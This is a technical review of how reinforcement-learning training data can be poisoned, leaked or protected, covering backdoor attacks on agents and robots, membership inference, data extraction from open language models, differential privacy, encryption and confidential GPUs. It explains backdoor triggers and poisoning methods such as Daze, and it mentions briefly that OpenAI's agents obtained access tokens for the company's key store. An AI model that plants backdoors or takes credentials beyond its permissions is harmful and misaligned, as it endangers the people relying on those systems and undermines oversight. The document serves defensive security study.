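| Huang and colleagues | The training process | Images and the policy update | A printed patch on the floor |
| Vyas and colleagues, TrojanentRL | A buffer library that the victim installs | States and rewards | White pixels in the corner of the image |
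| Rathbun and colleagues, Daze | A simulator that the victim installs | Some states and the results of some actions | A pattern in what the agent observes |

In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vyas (2025), who was also lead author on the TrojanentRL work, objects that earlier research typically gives the attacker full control of the training pipeline. An attacker with that much control could do plenty of damage without a backdoor, so success under those conditions is weak evidence of the danger to a reasonably careful firm.

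Some papers understate the access their attacks need. Huang and colleagues write that their attacker can only add visual triggers to a small fraction of the training data, but their training procedure also includes an extra update that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour. Editing images alone would not produce that update. TooBadRL's attacker supposedly doesn't control the training algorithm, but calculates the trigger from the policy network's gradients and monitors the policy's performance throughout training. *Safety in Embodied AI* still lists TooBadRL as data poisoning.

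The researchers making this objection have their own attacks to promote, and they don't always describe rival attacks the way the inventors of those attacks do. Vyas and colleagues write that SleeperNets requires knowledge of how the environment moves from one state to the next, but Rathbun and colleagues write that it doesn't. Vyas and colleagues also describe their own attack inconsistently. They list it in a table as modifying actions, but write in the text that it works through rewards instead.

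An attacker doesn't need to break in, however, if the victim installs the attacker's code, as happens in a supply-chain attack. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that developers installed along with test builds of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. They also cite CVE-2024-3094, a flaw that somebody deliberately hid in widely used software to let outsiders run commands. The tampered package behind the Mercor breach is a more recent example. The attackers were after passwords or control of machines, not an agent's behaviour. These cases show that tampered code can reach careful developers, but not that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor in an agent.

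Daze, the simulator attack mentioned earlier, strengthens the reply because it works without access to rewards. When the trigger appears and the agent does not take the target action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps. The agent then does badly, and the victim's own unaltered reward function penalizes it. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator runs normally. Rathbun and colleagues transferred a policy trained this way to a real robot, which accelerated into another robot at a crossing when they showed it the trigger.

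The objection is weakest for offline datasets. Anyone who publishes a dataset can alter every record before a firm downloads it, which is all the access that Zhao and colleagues assume. For live training, the strength of the objection depends on how well the firm protects its machines. The intruders on exposed Ray clusters could run any command, which is roughly the access that SleeperNets requires. A well-protected cluster would rule out most of these attacks unless the attacker came in through a supplier or an insider.

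An attacker who has altered the training data must also produce the trigger once the agent is at work. Pixels in a fixed corner of the image are easy to add in a video game, but on a working robot the attacker would probably need access to the camera feed. Triggering the Walker2d backdoor requires control of the robot's sensor readings every ten steps, and an attacker with that control could make the robot fall in other ways. To use a printed patch, the attacker needs only a moment on the warehouse floor. Triggers that a visitor could carry in are therefore a more realistic danger to the firm than those that worked best in simulation.

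## What can someone learn from the data, or from the trained agent alone?

An intruder who can read training data but not change them can't plant a backdoor, but the data may still be worth stealing. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists patients' treatment records, room layouts and customers' shopping histories as examples of what offline datasets can contain. A single transition can record a diabetic patient's blood sugar, the doctor's change to the insulin dose and the result. A trajectory can record a driver's whole trip from home to work, and deleting the driver's name would hide little because both addresses would remain.

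The warehouse firm's images show its shelves and stock. Even without the images, a thief could get a floor plan by plotting all the robots' recorded positions, since the robots only go where there is no shelf. A rival could also train a model to predict the rewards from the states and actions, and so get a rough copy of the firm's grader. Deleting the rewards before sharing the data makes the grader harder to copy, but not impossible, because inverse reinforcement learning can estimate a reward function from a skilled agent's behaviour. However, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *How You Act Tells a Lot* that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour.

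A firm can secure all these records and still leak some of their contents, because it has to put the trained policy into its robots. Anyone who buys, borrows or films a robot can see what the policy does.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker must already have the record, so the attack only confirms a suspicion, but that can still be harmful. If a hospital trained a policy only on patients with HIV, proving that somebody's record was in the training data reveals the diagnosis.

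Pan and colleagues thought the question didn't apply to reinforcement learning, because agents collect their data as they learn. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by attacking offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset exists before training starts. This was the first membership inference attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent. The targets were simulated robots trained with BCQ, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the actions in its dataset. This may make BCQ agents unusually easy to attack.

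The attacker never sees the network's weights, only what the policy does from a given starting state. The attack has five steps.

1. The attacker collects other trajectories from the same task and trains a "shadow" policy on some of them, using the same algorithm as the victim. The attacker therefore knows exactly which trajectories the shadow policy learned from.
2. The attacker runs the shadow policy and pairs each run with a collected trajectory that began in the same state. Some of those trajectories were in the shadow policy's training data and others weren't.
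3. The attacker throws away the states and rewards and keeps the two sequences of actions, trimming long ones and repeating the last action of short ones until the lengths match. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has three motors, so each pair becomes a grid with six rows and one column per time step.
4. A neural network, the attack classifier, learns from these labelled pairs to tell training trajectories from the rest.
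5. The attacker runs the victim's policy from the starting state of the suspect trajectory, pairs the two in the same way, and gives the pair to the classifier.

Gomrokchi and colleagues tried to tell whether trajectories had been in the training data, testing them one at a time and in groups of 50 that were either all in the data or all outside it. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

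| Robot | Maximum steps per trajectory | Accuracy, one trajectory | Accuracy, 50 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 67% | 72% |
| Hopper | 500 | 84% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 55% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | 81% | 96% |
| Ant | 10 | 62% | 88% |
| Ant | 200 | 79% | 98% |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy above 84% for single trajectories across all three robots, but only Hopper reached 84%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. The results for groups of trajectories vary less, and they matter most when one person, such as a chatbot user with a long conversation history, contributes many trajectories.

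A trajectory leaks more than a single transition does because each state depends on the action before it. Thousands of records in the warehouse contain a left turn, but very few contain the same hundred actions in the same order. To test this, Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on fake trajectories made of actions drawn at random from the whole dataset, and its accuracy fell markedly. Shuffling the training data doesn't stop the attack, which works even though BCQ's replay buffer already shuffles transitions before the policy learns from them.

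Longer trajectories also gave better policies, which makes the effect of length hard to interpret. Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that a better policy has a more predictable relationship to its training data, but a longer sequence also gives the classifier more to compare, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations. It is unclear whether the outside trajectories came from the same data-collecting policy as the training ones. If they didn't, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize which policy collected the data.

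#### Later tests on robots that copy demonstrations

Newer evidence suggests the leak can be worse than this. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learned by copying demonstrations, without rewards, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. For each of four sets of simulated tasks, the researchers trained on half of the demonstrations, about 200 trajectories, and tried to distinguish those demonstrations from the other half.

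The simplest attack compares the model's action with the recorded one and treats a small error as a sign that the transition was in the training data. With the OpenVLA model, a random training transition had a smaller error than a random outside one 92% of the time. Averaging the errors over whole trajectories raised this to 100%. With another model, π0-fast, the figure was 97% for both transitions and trajectories. But when the attacker allowed only 1% false alarms, the attack found 97% of the training trajectories and 73% of the training transitions.

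Another attack measured how smoothly the robot moved when shown a trajectory's images, without needing the recorded actions, since a model may reproduce familiar demonstrations more steadily. This worked almost perfectly on OpenVLA but not much better than guessing on π0-fast. Peng and colleagues report results at false-alarm rates as low as 0.1%, but they tested only 100 trajectories from outside the training data, so a result at that rate means no false alarms in 100 tries.

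The leak appeared early in training. After 1,000 steps OpenVLA completed 60% of its tasks and the attack on single transitions already scored 80%. Later versions completed around 70% of their tasks, and the attack scored about 92%. Stopping early would therefore sacrifice skill and still leave most of the leak. Adding noise to the robot's actions hid the training data better but badly damaged its performance. The best compromise was to switch off random parts of the network while the robot was working, which cut the attack's score to 72% and left the robot completing 67% of its tasks. (Data owners can use the same inference to look for unauthorized use of their data.)

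*Leaky Students* (2026) extends the attack to language models trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. The attacker prompts the student with a record they suspect was in its training data, samples several answers, and measures how much more likely those answers are under the student than under reference models trained without that record.

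### Reconstructing the training environment

Membership inference requires a record suspected of being in the training data. Pan and colleagues recovered floor plans without any records, using the behaviour of agents that had learned to navigate them.

In one paper's motivating example, a DQN agent saw a small map from above and learned a route around the obstacles. When the researchers removed the obstacles, the agent still took the same detour. It had memorized the map, so its route showed where the obstacles used to be.

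In the main experiment, agents learned to reach a goal on 20 maps of 7 by 7 cells, designed to resemble real floor plans. They sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy for its action in any situation but couldn't see the map or the network's weights. The attack starts with random floor plans, computes the best policy for each, and counts how often that policy's actions match the victim's. It keeps the plans with the most matches, splices pairs of them together, flips each cell between wall and floor with 5% probability, and repeats.

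The search recovered 95.83% of the cells when the policy revealed the probability of every action, and 89.55% when it revealed only the chosen action. On a 49-cell map, these are about two and five mistakes, respectively. Generating plans at random and keeping the best match already recovered 69% and 61% of the cells, so the more sophisticated search adds less than the first two percentages suggest.

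The attacker also knew a lot in advance, including the reward function, the location of the goal, and the rule that walls are one cell thick. A real warehouse has far more than 49 cells, and the attacker would have to work out a new policy for every candidate plan.

Pan and colleagues' second attack tries to identify which of several candidate environments an agent was trained in. The attacker trains policies in every candidate environment, runs each policy in all of them, and trains a classifier on the resulting scores. With six candidates for each robot, the classifier identified the physical configuration 81% of the time for Hopper and 82% for HalfCheetah. With nine candidates for a two-legged walker, it was correct 89% of the time. In a car-racing game, it identified the road friction from five options 94% of the time. Friction can indicate what a road is made of or what the weather was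 like during training.

Pan and colleagues expect policies that generalize well to leak less, because a policy that can plan a route through any building doesn't need to memorize a particular one, but they didn't test this. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) later reused their search to check whether an agent had forgotten an environment that its owner wanted erased. If the erasure worked, the search should recover only a random map.

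#### Language models that repeat their training data

An attacker can extract training data from some language models without starting from a known or guessed record. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Developers introduce that marker late in training, so what the model writes next tends to resemble data from that stage. They extracted prompts and worked solutions from reinforcement learning, and examples from earlier fine-tuning.

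Many outputs were not exact copies. In one, a maths question matched a training example except for the wrong answers in its multiple-choice list. The two scored 70% on a character-by-character comparison, too low to count as memorized, but 0.986 out of 1 on a comparison of meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching text alone would miss at least nine-tenths of what they extracted. They also trained a new model on the extracted data and recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance, so a competitor could benefit from the leak. The attacker must control the raw text that reaches the model. Companies that offer a model only through their own interface don't normally allow that, so the attack doesn't directly apply to them.

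### Differential privacy

The main defence against membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what training outputs. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one record. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

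A small $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means the output would have been nearly as likely without the record. $\delta$ (delta) allows a small exception to that limit.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. Whatever the attacker sees, it can be at most $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely with the record as without it. The attacker's belief can therefore rise to at most

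$$\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 73\%.$$

An attacker who started with a 10% belief could reach about 23%. The limit holds for any method of attack, including those not yet invented, and even if the attacker knows every other record. But it weakens fast as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the 50% belief can rise to 99.995%.

For the guarantee to mean much, $\delta$ should also be well below one divided by the number of records. With $\delta = 0.000001$, a program can satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and still publish one record in full, picked at random from a million.

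The usual way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD. The algorithm computes the change each record would make to the network and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds random noise. The shrinking limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides most of what remains.

#### One transition or a whole trajectory

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If $D$ and $D'$ differ by one transition, the algorithm hides whether any single transition was in the data. This suits a dataset in which each person contributed one transition. A patient with ten recorded insulin adjustments gets much less protection, because the limits add up, and $\varepsilon = 1$ for each transition allows up to $\varepsilon = 10$ for all ten. To protect the patient, $D$ and $D'$ have to differ by the whole trajectory.

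Hiding a whole trajectory is harder than hiding a single transition, because there are far fewer trajectories than transitions. The smallest maze dataset in Gong and colleagues' experiments has a million transitions but only 1,976 trajectories. Each trajectory is a much larger share of the data, so hiding it takes more noise.

### PrivORL: training on synthetic data

PrivORL, a system by Gong and colleagues, applies differential privacy to the dataset instead of the agent. It trains a diffusion model, a network that generates new records by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The system first trains this model on public datasets for similar tasks, replacing 30% of each batch with the model's own most unusual outputs to make the eventual synthetic data more varied. It then trains the model on the sensitive data with DP-SGD. A firm can share the synthetic records and let others train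 agents on them without weakening the privacy guarantee, because nothing computed from the synthetic data alone can reveal more about the originals.

Gong and colleagues built one version that protects transitions and another that protects trajectories, both with $\delta = 0.000001$. They trained agents on the synthetic data with three offline algorithms and measured the agents' returns in the real task on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows these returns averaged over the three algorithms and, for the maze task, also over three mazes.

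| Task | Real data | Transitions, ε = 10 | Transitions, ε = 1 | Trajectories, ε = 10 | Trajectories, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 79 | 69 | 52 | 42 | 30 |
| Kitchen robot | 23 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 53 | 44 | 30 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the mazes, protecting transitions at $\varepsilon = 10$ reduced the return by about 12%. Protecting trajectories at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is closer to what a patient would want, reduced it by 62%. Producing more synthetic data can recover some of the lost return. With one of the algorithms, and with transitions protected at $\varepsilon = 10$, increasing the synthetic data from one million to five million transitions raised the average return across all tasks from 61 to 67.

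Gong and colleagues recommend a budget such as $\varepsilon = 10$, despite its weak formal limit, because it stopped the membership inference attack they tried on the diffusion model. Without differential privacy, the attack found 86% of the training transitions in the kitchen and HalfCheetah datasets with a 1% false alarm rate. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it found less than 2% in every dataset, little better than guessing. This test covered only one attack, on the version that protects transitions. Whole trajectories leaked more in the experiments on trained policies, and Gong and colleagues didn't report the same test for the version that protects them.

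The experiments also assume that every transition came from a different person. To create such data, Gong and colleagues split simulated trajectories into single steps and sampled from them. Records from hospitals or warehouse robots usually contain several transitions from the same patient or robot.

The computing requirements are manageable. For one maze, the transition version took about four hours and needed 21 GB of graphics memory during private training, and the trajectory version took about five hours and needed 40 GB. Finding suitable public data may be harder. Leaving out the public datasets reduced returns by 26% in one maze, and the warehouse firm would need records from other warehouse operators willing to publish them.

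The original records still need protecting, because a thief who copies them gets everything, however private the synthetic version is. Training on encrypted data hides records from the computer doing the training but does not limit what the finished policy reveals.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts that many records share. Removing one trajectory from the warehouse data leaves thousands of others that pass the same shelves, so the data still reveals the floor plan. In PrivORL's experiments, agents trained on its synthetic data with one of the algorithms scored 70 to 91 in the sensitive mazes, compared with 7 or 8 for agents trained on data from a diffusion model that had used only the public mazes. PrivORL's synthetic data must therefore contain much information about the sensitive maze, including its layout and the location of the goal. A firm that considers its floor plan secret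 would have to keep even the synthetic data from outsiders.

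## What do encryption, signatures and protected hardware secure, and what do they slow down?

Differential privacy doesn't protect the original records, which are stored on disks, sent across networks and loaded into memory. Encryption turns them into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the right key. For the warehouse firm, it adds very little overhead. But encryption doesn't stop tampering by itself, and it doesn't protect the records from an intruder whose program has permission to use the key.

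### Stored data, moving data and their keys

Encryption at rest protects stored data, usually with AES, a cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. A thief who stole a disk holding 7 GB of replay buffer checkpoints could not read them without the key. On a running machine, however, the system decrypts the disk for any program with permission to read it, so an intruder there sees unencrypted files.

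Encryption in transit protects data on the network. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, lets a robot and the buffer agree on a fresh AES key over a connection that others can watch. Normally only the server, here the buffer, has to prove its identity, so the firm should also give each robot a certificate and have the buffer check it. Otherwise anyone who can reach the buffer can send it false transitions over an encrypted connection.

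Encryption doesn't protect data from someone who can also read the key, so firms often keep a master key in a key management service or in a hardware security module, a device that uses the key internally and never releases it. Each dataset has its own data key, and the firm stores an encrypted copy of that key next to the dataset. To read the data, the learner sends this copy to the service, which checks the learner's identity, decrypts the data key and returns it. This lets the firm change the master key without re-encrypting 7 GB of data. The firm can also destroy a data key to make every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable, which is easier than finding old checkpoints and backups.

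The drawback is that the service becomes the best target for an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for the company's own secret-key store. An intruder with such a token doesn't need to break the encryption.

### How to flip a reward without reading it

Suppose the firm encrypts its dataset with AES in counter mode, a common method. The cipher uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then flips each bit of the data where the stream has a 1. Decryption repeats the operation with the same stream, so if an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, only that bit of the decrypted data changes.

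Each record takes 7,061 bytes, including four for the reward. Computers usually store such a reward as a floating-point number, with one bit for the sign. An attacker who knows the layout, perhaps from open-source code, can flip that bit in every record without having the key or reading any of the records. This turns each +1 into −1 and each −1 into +1, so the robots would learn to collide with things and avoid delivering boxes.

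Disk encryption usually uses another mode, AES-XTS, in which changing one bit scrambles a 16-byte block, so an attacker can't make precise edits. But the attacker can still restore an older encrypted copy of the same part of the disk, and it will decrypt without an error.

Authenticated encryption catches altered ciphertext. The standard form, AES-GCM, is counter mode with a 16-byte tag calculated from the ciphertext and the key. If either the data or the tag has changed, the check fails and the program should refuse the record. Two details matter for a replay buffer:

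- Every encryption needs a number that the firm has never used before with that key. If two robots share a key and pick the same number, an eavesdropper can learn about both messages and may be able to forge tags. Giving each robot its own key avoids this.
- The tag should also cover the record's position. The learner reads each next state from the following record, so an attacker who reorders valid records changes what each action appears to have led to.

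#### Hashes, signatures and version numbers

Anyone who can check an AES-GCM tag can also create one, because both tasks use the same key. A learner that only needs to read the data could therefore forge tags. Digital signatures prevent this because the signer creates them with a private key, and everyone else checks them with a public key that can't produce new signatures.

In practice the firm signs a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole 7 GB dataset. A hash alone shows that a download arrived intact, but an attacker who replaces both the dataset and the hash published beside it will pass the check. If the hash is signed, the attacker also needs the firm's private key.

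An attacker can replace a dataset with an older version whose signature is still valid. Suppose the firm finds poisoned records in version 14 and publishes a clean version 15. If an attacker puts version 14 back, it will pass the signature check because the firm did sign it. The signed statement therefore has to include a version number, and the learner has to reject any version lower than the highest it has accepted. That highest number must be stored where the attacker can't reset it.

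A newly installed learner has no earlier version number to compare with, so it needs a recent signed statement of the current version, with an expiry date. Restoring an old checkpoint after a crash looks exactly like this attack, so somebody has to sign a new statement that approves the older contents under a higher version number.

### Signing a buffer that changes every second

Signing an offline dataset once is easy, but a live replay buffer gains and loses records constantly. The firm could have each robot sign every record before sending it. ML-DSA-65, one version of the main US post-quantum signature standard, produces 3,309-byte signatures, which would add 47% to the size of each record. If the robot signs 256 records together instead, the signature adds about 0.2%. Numbering the batches in order makes missing or duplicate batches detectable.

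Signing transitions in batches works well when they enter the replay buffer, but makes them slow to verify when the learner samples them. The learner picks 256 transitions at random from a million, so nearly all of them come from different signed batches. Checking a batch's signature requires reading all 256 of its transitions, so the learner would have to read about 65,000 transitions, or 460 MB, to verify one training batch.

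To build a hash tree, the buffer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. For a million records this takes 20 levels. Changing any record changes the root, so the buffer only has to sign the root, together with a version number and the time.

To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the buffer sends the 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes) along the path from that record to the root. The learner recalculates the root from them and compares it with the signed one. A transition needs two neighbouring records, but these share nearly the whole path, so the proofs for a training batch of 256 transitions take about 164 KB, which adds less than 5% to the batch's size. When a new record replaces an old one, the buffer recalculates only the 20 hashes above it.

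Signing a new root every second would give the learner a snapshot at most about a second old, a delay that hardly matters when the buffer holds more than a day of experience. The tree should also cover the sampling priorities, because otherwise someone could alter them without changing any hash.

An intruder who controls the buffer's server could sign a false root. A small separate program should therefore hold the signing key and sign a new root only after checking that each added record came in a batch signed by a robot. Even then, the signature shows only where a record came from. A robot with a false GPS reading will sign the resulting false reward, and so will one running inside a simulator that produces false data.

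### The 2025 guidance

The NSA's *AI Data Security*, which six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published together in May 2025, recommends AES-256 for encryption, with TLS or post-quantum encryption for data in transit. It also recommends storage devices whose cryptography meets FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Hashes should accompany the data so that users can detect changes. The original dataset should carry a quantum-resistant signature, and whoever makes a later revision should sign that too. The agencies explicitly include data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences into rewards.

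Hash checks can protect image datasets against an inexpensive poisoning attack. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy the domains that have expired and change the images there. The NSA estimates that controlling enough images to poison a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the list includes a hash of each original image, users can discard any image that has changed.

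For storage, the agencies recommend an append-only signed database where feasible. Editing a record in such a database adds a new entry and keeps the old one. The learner should check the database's certificate at the start of each training run, and if the check fails, the firm should abort the run and audit the whole database. An append-only database suits offline datasets better than replay buffers, which are designed to delete their oldest records. Still, ten warehouse robots that each record one transition a second produce only about 6 GB a day, so the firm could keep an append-only log alongside the buffer. A simulator that produces 10,000 transitions a second would fill 6 TB a day, so the firm might keep only the signed roots and a sample of the records.

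### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The advice about quantum-resistant signatures now looks more urgent than it did in 2025. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

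The statement doesn't name the broken algorithms, but the companies' remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace the methods for agreeing on keys and for signing. The weaknesses are therefore probably in those methods and not in AES. If so, the warehouse's encrypted disks are as safe as before, provided the firm didn't protect their keys with one of the weak methods. Its older TLS connections and signatures are more likely to be a problem.

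Attackers can store encrypted traffic until they are able to read it, a practice that ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes as "harvest now, decrypt later". The threat is greater for patient treatment records, which will still be valuable by then, than for last year's warehouse images, which may not be. Signatures have a similar problem, because someone who learns to forge the firm's old signature could pass off an altered dataset as the 2026 original. The firm can prevent this by signing its old datasets again with a post-quantum key while it still knows they are genuine.

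Governments differ somewhat in tone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports a joint US statement that recent AI advances pose no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still wants organizations to finish their highest-priority changes by 1 January 2031. It also tells them to adopt post-quantum settings for TLS now and to find out their cloud provider's plans, which is good advice for a firm that trains on rented machines.

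Unlike these weaknesses, a quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November does concern the new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, but it is far from practical. IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky told ITPro, in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to carry it out. Lyubashevsky recommends the highest security level an application can support, and systems that make it easy to replace an algorithm. For training data, that means recording which algorithm was used to sign each dataset and keeping the ability to sign it again.

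Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used a model to find a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version. The attack didn't affect any system in use.

### What encryption costs the warehouse

A training batch of 256 random transitions contains 512 images and takes up about 3.6 MB. NVIDIA has claimed that an ordinary processor can run AES-GCM at 4 GB/s, which would decrypt the batch in 0.9 milliseconds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a measured rate of 13.9 GB/s on one core of a recent Intel server processor. At that speed, one core could decrypt a batch in 0.26 milliseconds, or more than 3,800 batches a second. A 7 GB checkpoint would take about half a second.

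Encryption speed depends heavily on the software. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, got only 1.82 GB/s from their own encryption program. At that speed, encrypting a batch would take 2 milliseconds. A firm should measure its own system before deciding that encryption adds no delay.

Checking the hash tree may take longer than decryption. At 2 GB/s, a plausible speed for SHA-256 on a processor with built-in support for it, hashing the batch takes 1.8 milliseconds. The learner can prepare the next batch while the graphics processor works on the current one, so neither step has to slow training unless the updates are very short.

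Post-quantum encryption adds little network traffic. Patton and Schwabe (2025) report in *Prepping for post-quantum* that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern pre-quantum method. The robot exchanges these 2,272 bytes once per connection, and they are about a third the size of a single camera image.

### Protecting data while the learner uses them

Ordinary training doesn't work on encrypted data, so the images and rewards have to be decrypted in memory at some point, where a cloud operator could read them. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields them from the machine's operator.

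The first widely used version, Intel's SGX, protected a single program in what Intel calls an enclave. According to *Citadel* (2021), the most expensive SGX machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud had only 168 MB of protected memory, about a fortieth of the warehouse buffer, and enclaves ran two to three times slower than ordinary programs. *MammothDP* (2026) explains that newer designs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV protect an entire virtual machine, the self-contained computer that a cloud customer rents. The firm can then run its usual training software inside without rewriting it.

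Confidential GPUs extend the protection beyond the CPU. The CPU encrypts whatever it sends to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts it inside its own package. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs.

#### What attestation proves

Before sending its data, the firm needs evidence that the receiving machine is really protected, and attestation provides that evidence.

1. The firm prepares its training software and records the hash.
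2. The cloud machine loads the software into a protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes what it loaded.
3. The processor signs a report that contains this hash and a random number from the firm, so that an old report won't pass. The GPU adds a report of its own. Both signatures lead back to keys that the manufacturers vouch for.
4. The firm's key service checks the signatures, compares the hash with the recorded one, and only then sends the data key, over a connection that ends inside the protected machine.

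Attestation proves that a genuine chip started the expected software, but not that the software is safe. *Citadel* gives the example of a dishonest model owner whose training code compresses users' data and sends it out through a permitted output channel. The code's hash would still match, because everyone agreed to run that code. If the firm installed a tampered buffer library, like the one in TrojanentRL, before recording the hash, attestation would confirm that the tampered library was in place.

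The attestation report also describes only the protected machine's state at startup, so it won't show whether somebody exploits a bug an hour later. The operator still controls the disks and could give the machine last week's encrypted buffer, so the version numbers are needed here as well.

### How much confidential GPUs slow training

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, ran the same workload on the same machine with and without protection. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only its overhead.

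| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 8 GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| The same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model of a different design, 8 GPUs | 11% more time per step |
| Generating text on 4 GPUs, well-tuned software | 1.5% less output |
| Generating text on 1 GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% less output |
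| Test program sending 181 separate commands per step | 141% more time per step |
| The same commands recorded and sent as one | 4% more time per step |

The arithmetic inside a GPU ran at nearly full speed. The cost came from communication, mostly between GPUs when training large models.

None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, where small networks are common. A small network like DQN's sends the GPU many short commands, and protection added about 12 microseconds to each command in the tests. If one update needs 100 commands, that adds 1.2 milliseconds, several times as long as decrypting the batch. An actor that asks the GPU for one action at a time also incurs this delay repeatedly. Recording the whole update once and replaying it as a single command could fix the problem for updates, judging by the last two rows of the table.

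The firm should also avoid sending records to the GPU one by one. Moving the 3.6 MB batch in one piece takes roughly 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds at the measured speeds. Elsewhere, Asad and Grunseid give a slower rate of 3.5 GB/s, at which it would take about a millisecond. Each small transfer takes 3 to 6 microseconds to start, so 256 separate transfers would add about 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds.

Training across several machines is harder because confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card, so data must go through the main processor. This matters for language-model agents, whose learner regularly sends new weights to actors elsewhere. A 41-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 82 GB. Sending it at 10 GB/s through one GPU's encrypted link would take about 8 seconds, or about one second if split across eight GPUs' links. Asad and Grunseid describe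 this obstacle but didn't measure it.

Older estimates by Lee and colleagues were much worse. They predicted that training on four protected GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Sending fewer, larger messages between the GPUs cut the GPT-2 XL figure to about three times as long. NVIDIA hadn't released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated its encryption with their own code, which they could check against real hardware only for a single GPU. In measurements on Blackwell, the encrypted links between GPUs lost only 10–18% of their bandwidth. The two studies used different chips and divided the work between GPUs differently, but the measured figures are the better guide for a firm choosing hardware now.

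### Attacks on the memory bus

Several attacks published in 2025 broke this protection with an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An attacker who watches the memory can therefore see when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets from the pattern, which is how TEE.fail worked. Another attack, Battering RAM, used its interposer to make two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, which also exposed secrets.

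According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the TEE.fail attackers extracted an Intel key that certifies attestation reports. Someone with that key could sign a report that presents an unprotected machine as protected, and the warehouse's key service would release the data key.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop attacks by people with physical access to the machine. AMD has since added protection against some attacks on memory. A full remedy would need a new encryption engine inside the processor, and as of 2026 *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for one unrealistic. Intel once sold a personal-computer version of SGX whose encryption changed with every write and resisted these attacks, but it discontinued that version partly because of its performance.

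The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings, where a technician would have to open a server and insert a device without anyone noticing. It is less reasonable if the firm rents cheap GPUs from a company it knows little about. The hardware is supposed to protect the data from the operator, who also has the easiest physical access to the machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes additional evidence that a protected machine is in a known data centre, which attestation alone doesn't provide.

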